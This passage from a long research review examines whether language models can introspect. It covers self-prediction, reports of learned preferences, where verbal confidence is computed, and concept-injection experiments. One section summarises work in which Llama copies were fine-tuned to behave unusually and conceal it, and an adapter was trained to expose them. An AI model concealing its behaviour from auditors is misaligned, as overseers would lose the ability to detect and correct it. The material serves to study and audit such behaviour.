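The two experiments are compatible, even though 53% agreement is below the level at which random errors ruined the explanations. The experiment with random errors used a learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) five times as high. At the usual rate, even very noisy labels did little damage. The 70% figure therefore describes one training set-up and is not a general threshold.

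A test of six learning rates produced evidence against Guo and colleagues' account. At higher rates, the model's behaviour moved further from the labels, so on their account its explanations should have matched its behaviour less closely. The explanations did become less accurate overall, but their advantage in describing the current model rather than the original one grew. At the lowest rate, there was no advantage. Some growth is expected because an advantage can arise only where the two models behave differently, and more drift creates more such cases. But on their account, a large drift should have removed the advantage, as it did without the penalty, and it did not. Guo and colleagues suggest that large training steps may push the model to base its explanations on the computation that already produces its answers.

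The number of parameters trained also mattered. Most of these experiments trained all of them. With low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original parameters unchanged and train a comparatively small added set, the advantage appeared only when the added set was fairly large. Kirchhof and colleagues trained a small added set, which may have contributed to their negative result, though their task was harder in other ways too.

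### Comparing a model with a near-copy

To check whether a model's current behaviour had simply become easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on that behaviour and on correct explanations of it. The copy explained the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the first model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. The copy did worse even though it had better labels, which described the current behaviour directly.

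Binder and colleagues found that a Llama model predicted its own responses better than GPT-4o did, but they found no such advantage when models predicted whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them. Self-prediction also failed for several properties of long responses. They suggest that a model may predict itself by simulation, internally computing the answer it would give and then identifying the property in question. A model can do this for a short answer before writing anything, but probably not for a whole paragraph.

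According to Singh and colleagues, simulation would count as privileged access, because an outsider cannot recover the simulated answer from the prompt. It would not require the model to represent its own state as such. Lindsey similarly takes these results to show that models are good at modelling themselves, but not that they are aware of how they process information. Simulation would be enough to tell whether a hint decided an answer, because the model would do internally what the experimenter does by asking the question with and without the hint.

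A different objection concerns the choice of observer. A model might predict itself best only because no other model resembles it as closely. This is the argument of Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, who also co-wrote the argument about the sleeping man with a fever. They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differ in grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and measured each model's preference in two ways:

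Direct: log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)  
Prompted: log P("1") − log P("2"), when asked which sentence is better

The direct measure uses the probability the model gives each sentence, which shows what the model is likely to write. The prompted measure uses the model's judgements about the sentences. If models can introspect, a model's judgements should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a near-identical model, such as one that differs only in its random starting point.

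In tests by Song and colleagues, models usually picked the grammatical sentence, both when asked and when judged by the probabilities they assigned, but the correlation between the two preferences never exceeded 0.25 for any model. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a similar model. The result was the same when models chose the next word of a text, even for random strings of words, where no choice was correct and models had little reason to agree with one another.

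Song and colleagues only prompted their models, while Binder and colleagues trained theirs, so both results can be right if training creates the link. The experiments on hints fit that reading, since before training Qwen3-8B explained the effect of cues correctly only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt. The fresh copy in those experiments also resembled the model it explained much more closely than GPT-4o resembles Llama, which largely answers the objection about similarity.

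Some evidence suggests that larger models need no special training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (their tendencies to respond in particular ways), and that this ability emerges from standard training. It also reports that success on one task does not readily carry over to others.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Nisbett and Wilson suspected that clinicians and stockbrokers who correctly reported how they weighed evidence were only reciting their professional training. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models preferences that no profession teaches. They made up 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats. Each character scores an option as

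U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where the x values are features such as floor area and ceiling height, rescaled to a common range, and the w values are random weights from −100 to 100. The character picks the option with the higher score, so Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices by each character, without seeing the weights. The researchers then used new choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each feature. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature in separate conversations, so the models could not infer their preferences by looking back at their own choices.

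In a second round, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows how well the weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used.

| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from a model that never learned them | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
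| Random preferences, after training on reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row shows that the models' reports about random preferences did not come from common sense. The second shows that, before any training in self-reporting, the models could already partly report what they had learned. The improvement in the third row came from examples about other characters, so memorised reports cannot explain it. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found in people on a comparable task is about 0.80.

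The last two rows cover characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The improvement on these characters is welcome, since most of what people want to know about a model did not come from such fine-tuning. But anyone might guess that Valjean would care about price, and the researchers had no outside model for comparison. Training on reports may have taught the models to express common-sense preferences on the requested scale, which would raise the correlation without giving them better access to how they choose.

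Even for random preferences, the source of the reports is uncertain. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to choose as Macbeth does might also train it to describe Macbeth's preferences. The description would then be accurate without depending on the process that makes the choices. If someone later altered that process directly, the description would stay the same and become false.

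### Accurate choices first, accurate reports later

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, whose internal workings they could examine, to find out whether choices and reports share a source. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the choices alone. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reported its new preferences accurately. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models tended to contradict their choices, for reasons that remain unclear.

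In the 32-billion-parameter model, accurate reports came much later than accurate choices. Faithfulness here is the correlation between the weights the model reported and the weights it used.

| Training steps | Choices: correlation with intended weights | Reports: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The delay is evidence against the simplest version of the side-effect explanation, in which a true description comes automatically with the preference. But the delay may be specific to Qwen. In Gemma 4, a family of models from Google, either choices and reports improved together or the reports stayed poor. The delay also depended on how the researchers asked for reports. When they let the early Qwen model reason before reporting, its reports were far more faithful, perhaps because it could work through possible choices in writing.

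Atkinson and colleagues traced the improvement to where the model stored its preferences. When they removed the effects of training layer by layer, the later, faithful version lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. They suggest that the mechanism that puts information into words operates partway through the network, so it cannot use preferences that appear only after that point.

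They tested this idea by restricting training to some layers of a 14-billion-parameter model. When all 40 layers were trained, the model reported its preferences badly. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more faithful. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement did not come simply from training fewer parameters.

Atkinson and colleagues also wanted to identify faithful models without reading their reports. They taught the early and late versions of the 32-billion-parameter model the preferences of new characters, one at a time, through small adapters. For each adapter, they estimated how much every part contributed to the choices and to the reports. They compared the two sets of estimates using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

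The average similarity was 0.34 for 32 faithful models and 0.08 for 32 unfaithful ones. The most important layer in the faithful models was the 38th for both reports and choices, while in the unfaithful ones it was the 38th for reports but the 49th for choices. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

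The faithful models were all built on the late version and the unfaithful ones on the early version, so the difference might reflect something else that changed between the two versions. A second test avoids this problem by comparing how faithfully the early version described each of its 100 characters. Similarity was higher for characters it described more faithfully, but the correlation was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

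The scores also overlap too much to identify individual models reliably. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", one whose reports are faithful but not grounded.

### Rules that models follow but cannot state

Reporting five weights is easier than explaining a whole method, because the question names the features and the model only has to supply numbers. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* tests models on the harder task. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B to sort lists, look up colours in tables, solve chess puzzles and play an invented game, all without writing any reasoning. They then asked the models to explain their answers or state the rules.

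In the invented game, two pieces move on a four-by-four board, and a piece can capture only from certain squares. The models learned to play but made up false rules when asked about the game. Letting them reason freely during reinforcement learning did not help. They learned the game while writing incoherent reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B kept writing that it did not know the rules.

The models could explain, though not reliably, how to sort a list in increasing order, but anyone would guess that rule. In one version of the table task, the model had to add two numbers to find the right colour, and after training it often stated this rule correctly. But the researchers found that it had guessed the rule about as often before training. Without that check, they could have mistaken a good guess for self-knowledge.

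The failures don't show that models of this size can never explain themselves. Guo and colleagues found that, after training on explanations, both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B gave explanations that followed their current behaviour. The models in the game had no such training. They had also learned their tasks so narrowly that a model that could sort a list often struggled to insert one more number in the right place.

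Training can also teach a model to report behaviour it does not have. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to behave in unusual ways, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter that makes any such copy describe its own behaviour. On 56 models trained to hide what they do, an automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method. Even very small adapters worked to some extent, which suggests the information was already available in the models.

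But the adapter also produced many false reports. It tended to describe the behaviours in its training set even when a model did not have them. Training it to prefer accurate reports to invented ones improved its accuracy but did not solve the problem. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in the strict sense. A model that learns to list alternatives after every answer could fail in the same way, by naming possibilities that were common in its training text.

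### From choices to doubt

Simulating an answer would let a model report how a hint affects it, but not always how sure the model is. If the answer is a single token, as "20" might be, the model computes the probabilities of the other ages at the same time, so the spread is available to report. For a longer answer, the model would have to simulate several complete responses. Song and colleagues' result is discouraging even for single-token answers, because their models' judgements barely reflected the probabilities the models assigned. That result may not apply after training, since Binder and colleagues' models learned to reflect the frequency of responses that were absent from their training labels.

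A model may also express doubt because the question suggests that the answer is uncertain, as a question about an obscure pianist does. Random preferences avoid this problem because nothing in a question about flats reveals that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, so an accurate report has to draw on what the model learned. Park and colleagues' fictional events come closest to removing such cues from tests of doubt.

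This difference limits what the experiments with wrong labels imply for generic narratives. In the earlier example, a model answers 40 of 100 questions inconsistently. Expressing doubt on 40 questions chosen at random would match the model's actual consistency about 52% of the time, while expressing it on the 44 hard-looking questions would match 80% of the time. By analogy with the experiment on random errors, the second set might be accurate enough to connect the words of doubt to the model's state.

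But in that experiment the errors followed no pattern, so the model could not learn to predict them. The errors in the second set depend on how the question looks, so a model can learn to predict them from that instead of using its own state. Llama's labels also differed systematically from Qwen's behaviour, but predicting how a hint would affect another model is much harder than judging whether a question looks difficult.

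There is also little reason to expect training on choices to directly improve reports of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found no transfer between rating confidence in one answer and comparing confidence in two, although those tasks are much more alike than explaining choices and reporting doubt. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict themselves and saw no clear improvement on other tests of self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues treat confidence as a separate question, because a model can judge whether an answer is right from the answer itself, without knowing how it was reached. Their training improved reports about new preferences, but they tested only reports about preferences.

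## Where a stated confidence comes from inside the model

Training can connect words of doubt to a model's internal uncertainty only if the model has a usable signal of that uncertainty. Cacioli used a classifier to find a signal of likely errors in Gemma 3 4B before fine-tuning, but a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. To find out what a stated confidence depends on, researchers have to change the model's activations and see whether the confidence changes.

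Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this with Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from the same family. They showed it a trivia question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a request for a rating. The text ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A model processes text in order, so what it computes at the line break can depend on the answer but not on the request that follows.

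If the model works out its confidence only when asked, interfering with its activations at the line break should not push the rating in any particular direction. If the model evaluates the answer while reading it and stores the result, the interference should raise or lower the rating. Kumaran and colleagues tried five kinds of interference. One blocks attention, which lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one.

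| Method | What the researchers did | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added the average difference in activations between very confident and very unconfident cases, or subtracted it | Rose or fell accordingly |
| Patching | Blotted out the answer, then restored the original activation at the line break only | Recovered about 24% of the lost confidence |
| Noising | Replaced the activation at the line break with an average over 100 cases | Partly disrupted |
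| Swapping | Inserted the line-break activation from another question | Moved towards the other question's rating |
| Attention blocking | Stopped the final colon from drawing on the line break | Changed in about 21% of cases, against 10% for a control |

The first four methods had almost no effect one token after the line break. At the line break, they worked best around layers 21 to 26 of the model's 62, and at the colon only after about layer 30. This order suggests the model forms its confidence just after the answer, stores it there and reads it out later. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed no more ratings than the control did, so the model was apparently not evaluating the answer again at the colon.

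Information about confidence can also reach the rating without passing through the line break. The attention result in the table comes from a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. With the full list of ratings, cutting the link between the colon and the line break made no difference, probably because the hundred or more tokens between them could pass the information along. When Kumaran and colleagues stopped all later tokens from drawing on the answer, 70% of ratings changed, and 40% still changed when only the line break could draw on it.

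### What the stored signal contains

Suppose the model rates 20 as "Highly likely" to be Ken Noda's age. If an experimenter swaps in the line-break activation from a question where the model gave a low confidence rating, the rating for 20 tends to fall, even though the question and answer in the text are the same. The rating therefore depends on an internal state. But Kumaran and colleagues chose these low-confidence questions by the model's ratings, not by how much its answers varied. The swapped activation could lower the rating because it represents the spread of the model's answers, or only because it represents how obscure the question looks.

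Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model's confidence rating just repeats the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. They conclude that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

The ratings clearly depend on more than token probabilities, but the extra information doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. Some of the additional 38% could reflect a tendency to rate certain kinds of answer highly.

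The signal also seems to come from reading the answer, because interfering at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, did not affect the rating. The model would compute the same signal if someone else had written the same answer in the same text. This does not meet Lindsey's condition that a state must not influence its description through text the model has already written. The rating still draws on what this model knows, so it could be more accurate than an outsider's.

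In the main tests, the prompt forbade reasoning and the model replied with a short rating. A self-scrutiny narrative has a sentence about the supporting evidence before the percentage, so the model could base the percentage on that sentence. Kumaran and colleagues' test of Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, suggests this is possible. Patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but noising did not disrupt the ratings. Information about the rating built up over the written reasoning and was about as strong at its last token as at the line break. If a model can base its confidence on its reasoning, an invented memory of a profile of Noda could raise the percentage.

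### Which signal training picks up

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models use when they learn to predict their own accuracy. They trained ten open models to estimate, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. They then compared the estimates with both the true accuracy and the consistency of the model's answers, which they measured as

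C = 1 − H / log₂ M

where H is the entropy in bits of the model's probabilities for the M options. In Shi and colleagues' example, the model with probabilities 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 has a consistency of 0.69, and the one with 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 has a consistency of about 0.01.

The labels recorded accuracy, but on unfamiliar subjects the confidence estimates followed consistency more closely. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the estimates correlated with consistency at 0.94 and with accuracy at 0.81. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. The models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

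Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from examples how well it does on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer would. That knowledge helps little with a new subject, whereas the model can draw on how much its own answers vary for any question. When Qwen consistently chose the same wrong option, its estimated accuracy was much too high. These are the "honest mistakes" that Yona and colleagues describe.

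This is encouraging for the tracking hypothesis, because internal uncertainty carried over best from the training even though the labels did not contain it. It doesn't show that a model would put that uncertainty into words, because Yax and colleagues read each estimate from the activations with a small added component, and the models could no longer answer questions after the training. They also didn't train an outside observer on the same labels, so question difficulty might explain some of the match with consistency.

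### From delegating to reporting

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* extends the question to written reports, using two tasks with Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with the spread of its probabilities over the answer options when it answered the question separately. In the second, the Delegate Game, the model decides whether to answer a question or defer.

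According to *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, the model's stated confidence matched its uncertainty better than chance even before instruction training, and both instruction training and further fine-tuning improved the match. Fine-tuning on the Delegate Game alone also improved it, although the training labels were only "answer" or "delegate". That training included no confidence reports, so the model could not have improved by copying their wording.

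Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, found no transfer between rating confidence in one answer and choosing between two questions. The results may differ because delegating and reporting confidence both require judging a single question, whereas choosing between questions also requires comparing them.

Another possibility is that both tasks in the Llama experiment rely on how hard a question looks. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) addresses this with a version of the Delegate Game that discourages models from relying on cues to difficulty. After statistical adjustment for these cues, the entropy of models' answers was in most cases more closely related to their decisions to answer than to their confidence ratings. A model's decisions can therefore reflect uncertainty that does not show up in its ratings.

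After training in the Llama 3.1 experiment, the activations behind the model's confidence reports contained more information about its uncertainty when answering. The researchers then changed activations along directions related to confidence, where a direction is a pattern of change across many activations at once. This shifted the model's reports but left its accuracy largely the same, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model.

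*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* reports a similar result in a larger model. Directions found while the model answered questions also carried over to its stated confidence and decisions to delegate. Adding them changed how often it delegated, but the evidence from removing them was weaker, so the model probably has other ways to decide. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) finds that internal confidence signals influence whether a model declines to answer, and calls outwardly observable measures "noisy, partial readouts" of richer internal states.

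### Parts that push confidence up

A model may have a usable signal and still state a confidence that doesn't follow it. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit, or connected set of parts, that makes Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B state high confidence in wrong answers. They replaced a model's wrong answer in the transcript with the correct one and kept the cases where the model's confidence then fell sharply. They then traced which parts were responsible.

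In each model, 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce more than 70% of the preference for high confidence figures. Removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of that preference. Most of the important parts were the same across different sets of questions. In Qwen, this circuit shared only about three of its ten most important parts with the circuit for recalling the facts.

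Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the circuit responds to an answer's correctness. Qwen had answered "architect" when asked about Henry Feilden's occupation. They replaced this, one at a time, with the correct answer, "politician", and with "political leader", "priest" and "board game". Across many questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high confidence by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7 on their scale. They conclude that the circuit is largely insensitive to whether an answer is correct.

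But a circuit can track the model's internal uncertainty without tracking whether the answer is correct. A model that always answers "architect" should be confident in "architect" and doubtful about "politician", "priest" and "board game", whichever answer is correct, so the fall in confidence is compatible with a faithful report. The fall may also result from selection, since Zhao and colleagues started with answers that had unusually high confidence, and almost any replacement would have had less. They did not sample repeated answers, so their experiment cannot show whether the circuit tracks internal uncertainty.

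They also improved calibration by reducing how much the circuit raises stated confidence. On NQ-Open, Qwen's calibration error fell from 0.551 to 0.103 and its Brier score from 0.485 to 0.159. However, Qwen answered only about a fifth of these questions correctly, and stating 20% every time would also give a Brier score of about 0.16. So the improvement could have come almost entirely from lowering stated confidence across the board, without Qwen getting any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

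### Hedging without the signal

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, give more direct evidence that expressed doubt can change independently of internal uncertainty. They measured expressed doubt, which they call verbal uncertainty, by having another model judge how doubtful each answer sounded. They measured internal uncertainty, which they call semantic uncertainty, by entropy.

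Researchers found a direction for verbal uncertainty by comparing the questions a model answered with the most expressed doubt to those it answered with the least. They subtracted the average activations for the least doubtful group from those for the most doubtful group. Adding this direction to the activations made models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on other sets.

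Verbal and semantic uncertainty were only moderately related. In Llama 3.1 8B, their correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA. The average across the three datasets was about 0.3 for this model and two other small ones, but 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. The low figures partly reflect the method, because a model that declines to answer every time sounds doubtful even though its answers don't vary. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43% of the PopQA questions.

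Training on generic labels could have the same effect as adding this direction. If a model learned to shift its activations by a fixed amount before every answer, its narratives would sound more careful, but the doubt they express would match its answer distribution no better than before.

Ji and colleagues used the direction to make hedges more faithful, but they had to calculate the adjustment themselves. For each question, they measured how far semantic uncertainty exceeded verbal uncertainty and added the direction in proportion. On NQ-Open, the correlation in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.38 to 0.69, and the share of questions with a confident wrong answer fell from 40.2% to 26.2%, but refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.6%. Adding a random direction in the same way raised the correlation only to 0.45, so the result depended on using the right direction. Training on self-scrutiny narratives would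 have to teach the model to make this adjustment itself.

### Doubt as a courtesy

A model trained only to continue text may express doubt according to literary convention. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a 318-million-parameter model from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of premodern China, and did not train it further as an assistant.

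Researchers measured how well the model predicted sentences about real and invented history. They used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per token, so a perplexity of 30 corresponds to choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. The average was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones, and 133 for real events with an invented detail, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying after passing an examination. The model could therefore distinguish real history from fiction to some extent.

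The model's expressions of doubt did not reflect this. They appeared in 8.3% of responses to familiar questions and 3.5% of responses to unfamiliar ones, such as questions about modern technology. Chen and colleagues explain that officials in classical texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness before giving a confident answer. The model learned where the phrase usually appears. Such phrases resemble generic labels, because the people who wrote them were not describing the model's uncertainty.

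During training, the ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones rose from 1.21 to 1.50, while doubt about unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend. The ratio is weak evidence of growth because it comes from only three sentences of each kind, compared with 92 of each in the larger comparison, and the difference was not statistically significant even at the end of training. Tests of four English GPT-2 models supported the main result. All four had higher perplexity on invented events, but none expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions.

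Chen and colleagues show that a model can learn common phrases of doubt without connecting them to information it has. They also conclude that models need explicit training to express their uncertainty, which goes further than their evidence. Their largest model had 1.56 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance before such training. Also, perplexity measures how unexpected someone else's sentence is, not how much the model's own answers vary.

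### Checking a model trained on narratives

None of these experiments examined a model trained on self-scrutiny narratives, but their methods could be combined to test one. The test would need copies of a model trained on own-answer labels, generic labels and shuffled labels, with the same amount of doubt in each set. For each copy, an experimenter could:

1. Sample its answers again after training, and find the activations just after an answer that best predict how much the answers vary.
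2. Find a separate direction that makes the narratives sound more or less doubtful.
3. Choose pairs of questions that look equally hard but differ in how consistently the model answers them, and swap the activations found in step 1.
4. Replace the sentence about supporting evidence with one from another question, and see whether the stated percentage changes.

If training connected doubt to internal uncertainty, the swap should change the stated confidence by a predictable amount. The model answers the Noda question with 20 in seven attempts out of ten, so inserting the activation from a question it always answers the same way should raise its stated confidence from about 70 per cent towards 100. The effect should be larger in the copy trained on own-answer labels than in the one trained on shuffled labels. If training only encouraged hedging, activity along the direction from step 2 would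 rise on all questions, even those the model answers consistently, and the swap would have little effect on the stated confidence.

Step 4 tests whether the percentage depends on the written reasons. If replacing the sentence changes the percentage but swapping the activation does not, the stated confidence comes from those reasons. Comparing the parts of the model that affect its answers with those that affect its reports, as Atkinson and colleagues did for preferences, could then help locate a shared source.

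Testing the line about alternatives requires a more specific intervention, because a general signal of uncertainty cannot supply the ages 19 and 22. An experimenter could suppress the model's tendency to answer 19 and check whether 19 also disappears from the list. The claim to remember a profile of Noda is even harder to test, because the claimed cause is in the training data. The experimenter would have to train models with and without the profile and check whether the claim appears only in those trained with it.

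## Training models to detect changes in their own activations

A model's report of doubt is hard to check because an experimenter can only estimate the model's internal uncertainty, and because the wording of a question partly reveals that uncertainty. Concept injection avoids both problems. The experimenter adds a known pattern to the model's activations without changing the text, then asks the model whether it detects a change. The experimenter knows the right answer, and the model can't infer it from the text.

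### Planting a concept

Lindsey tried this with nine Claude models. To plant the concept "dust", the procedure is:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about dust." and record its activations at one layer, just before the reply.
2. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "dust". The difference is the concept's vector, v.
3. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its mind and will do so on some trials, and ask what it detects.
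4. While the model reads the question and replies, change its activations h at the same layer to

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. Another Claude model then grades the reply. A success has to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also has to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because a model that has already written "dust" could infer the injection from its own text.

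Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. None of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

The model failed on most trials, sometimes in odd ways. After an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". After a strong injection of "vegetables", it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Some model versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less often also reported injections when there were none. The Opus 4 version most often claimed to notice an apple or an elephant, and seems to have been filling a slot with a common word.

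Successful reports also contained details that nobody could verify. When Lindsey injected "constellations", Opus 4.1 named the concept and described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly in my processing". The word "constellations" depended on the injection, but the vividness may be confabulation that comes only from how people describe their thoughts.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies. Lindsey inserted an unsuitable word, "bread", at the start of the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey first injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model said it had meant to write the word and gave a reason. So the model's claim about its intention depended on its earlier activations, and changing them could make the claim false.

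### Noticing a thought or just saying yes

An injection could make a model say "yes" to any question, including one about injected thoughts. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in "yes" answers.

Small open models failed the same check. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. They measured how far an injection shifted the model towards "yes" when asked about an injected thought and when asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical in size and had a correlation of 0.999. If both answers shift equally, the "yes" carries no information about the injection, although an appendix to the paper treats the correlation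 as proof that the model really detects injections. *Introspection or entropy?* reports a similar test on open models and concludes that they do not introspect.

Size alone does not seem to produce the ability. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that a search over layers and strengths in a model with 405 billion parameters found no reply that met all of Lindsey's conditions. When the strength was high enough for the model to name the concept reliably, its text was nonsense.

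Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, offer a partial answer in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They accept that injecting some concept vectors may make a model more likely to say yes, but present evidence that this cannot account for all successful detections. They also trace detection to a two-stage process in which features that respond to the injection suppress later features that would otherwise produce the default answer, "no".

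Experimenters can avoid this problem by injecting a concept into one of several sentences and asking the model which one. Victor Godet proposed this test in a comment on the essay *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*. A general push towards "yes" can't help a model choose between sentence 3 and sentence 7. Hahami and colleagues' version injects the concept into each position in turn while keeping the sentences the same, so a preference for a particular position or sentence doesn't help either.

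### Training on injected concepts

Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to detect and name concepts injected at a single token. Before training, the model succeeded in 0.4% of trials and gave false alarms in 6.7% of trials without an injection. Afterwards, it succeeded in 85% of trials with concepts not in the training set, and gave no false alarms in 60 trials. Its accuracy was only 7.5 percentage points lower on these new concepts than on the training concepts, so it had learned much more than the specific vectors used in training.

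Only the concepts were new in that comparison. The task was the same as in training, and the 85% is for one injection strength. With no false alarms in 60 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. Fonseca Rivera thinks the model meets Lindsey's conditions of accuracy, grounding and internality, but does not claim that the model represents its own state as such.

Hahami and colleagues trained three Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. In every training example, the model's reply began "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", and only the number that followed counted towards the loss. This resembles a templated self-scrutiny narrative with one slot, except that the label in the slot comes from the model's internal state.

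The text contains no clue to the number, because the experimenters chose the position at random. A model that does not use its activations can do no better than to assign each position a probability of 1/10, which gives a loss of 3.32 bits. It can get a lower loss on new examples only by using the injected state. An outside observer with the same text could not beat 10% accuracy, so this experiment does not need a comparison with one, although tests of doubt do.

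They tested the models on 50 concepts kept out of training, using the same pool of 100 background sentences. They also gave the models a task that was not in the training, which was to say which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The figures are averages over many layers and injection strengths.

| Model | Finds the sentence (chance 10%): before | After | Picks the stronger injection (chance 50%): before | After |
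|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

Training clearly improved average performance on the first task with new concepts, most of all in the smallest model. The two larger models could already reach 100% at their best combination of layer and strength before training, so much of their improvement was in reliability across settings.

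The evidence of transfer to the second task is weak. Hahami and colleagues emphasise a rise from 30.2% to 52.2% in a version of the 1B model that had also learned to name the concept. But 52.2% is close to chance. They swapped the two strengths in each trial, so a model that always chose the first sentence would score 50%. The original 30.2% means that the model tended to choose the weaker injection, and after training it had no clear preference on average. At its best setting, the trained model chose the stronger injection every time, whereas before training it had not beaten chance at any setting. Because its average was only 52.2%, it must have done worse than that at other settings, so it had not learned a general rule for comparing strengths.

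Another gap in the training is that every example contained an injection and every reply began by affirming it. The models therefore learned where to look for a disturbance but not when to say that there was none. Similarly, a model trained on narratives that always express doubt could at best learn what to doubt, but not when to be certain.

Hahami and colleagues also trained copies of the 1B model with random noise in place of concepts, and these found the sentence only 14.9% of the time. The 3B and 8B models did not improve when trained with noise. When the training injections were always at the same layer, the 1B model reached 28.2% instead of 60.6%. The models seem to have learned to recognise disturbances like those in their training, rather than a general ability to monitor their activations.

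### Imitating good replies

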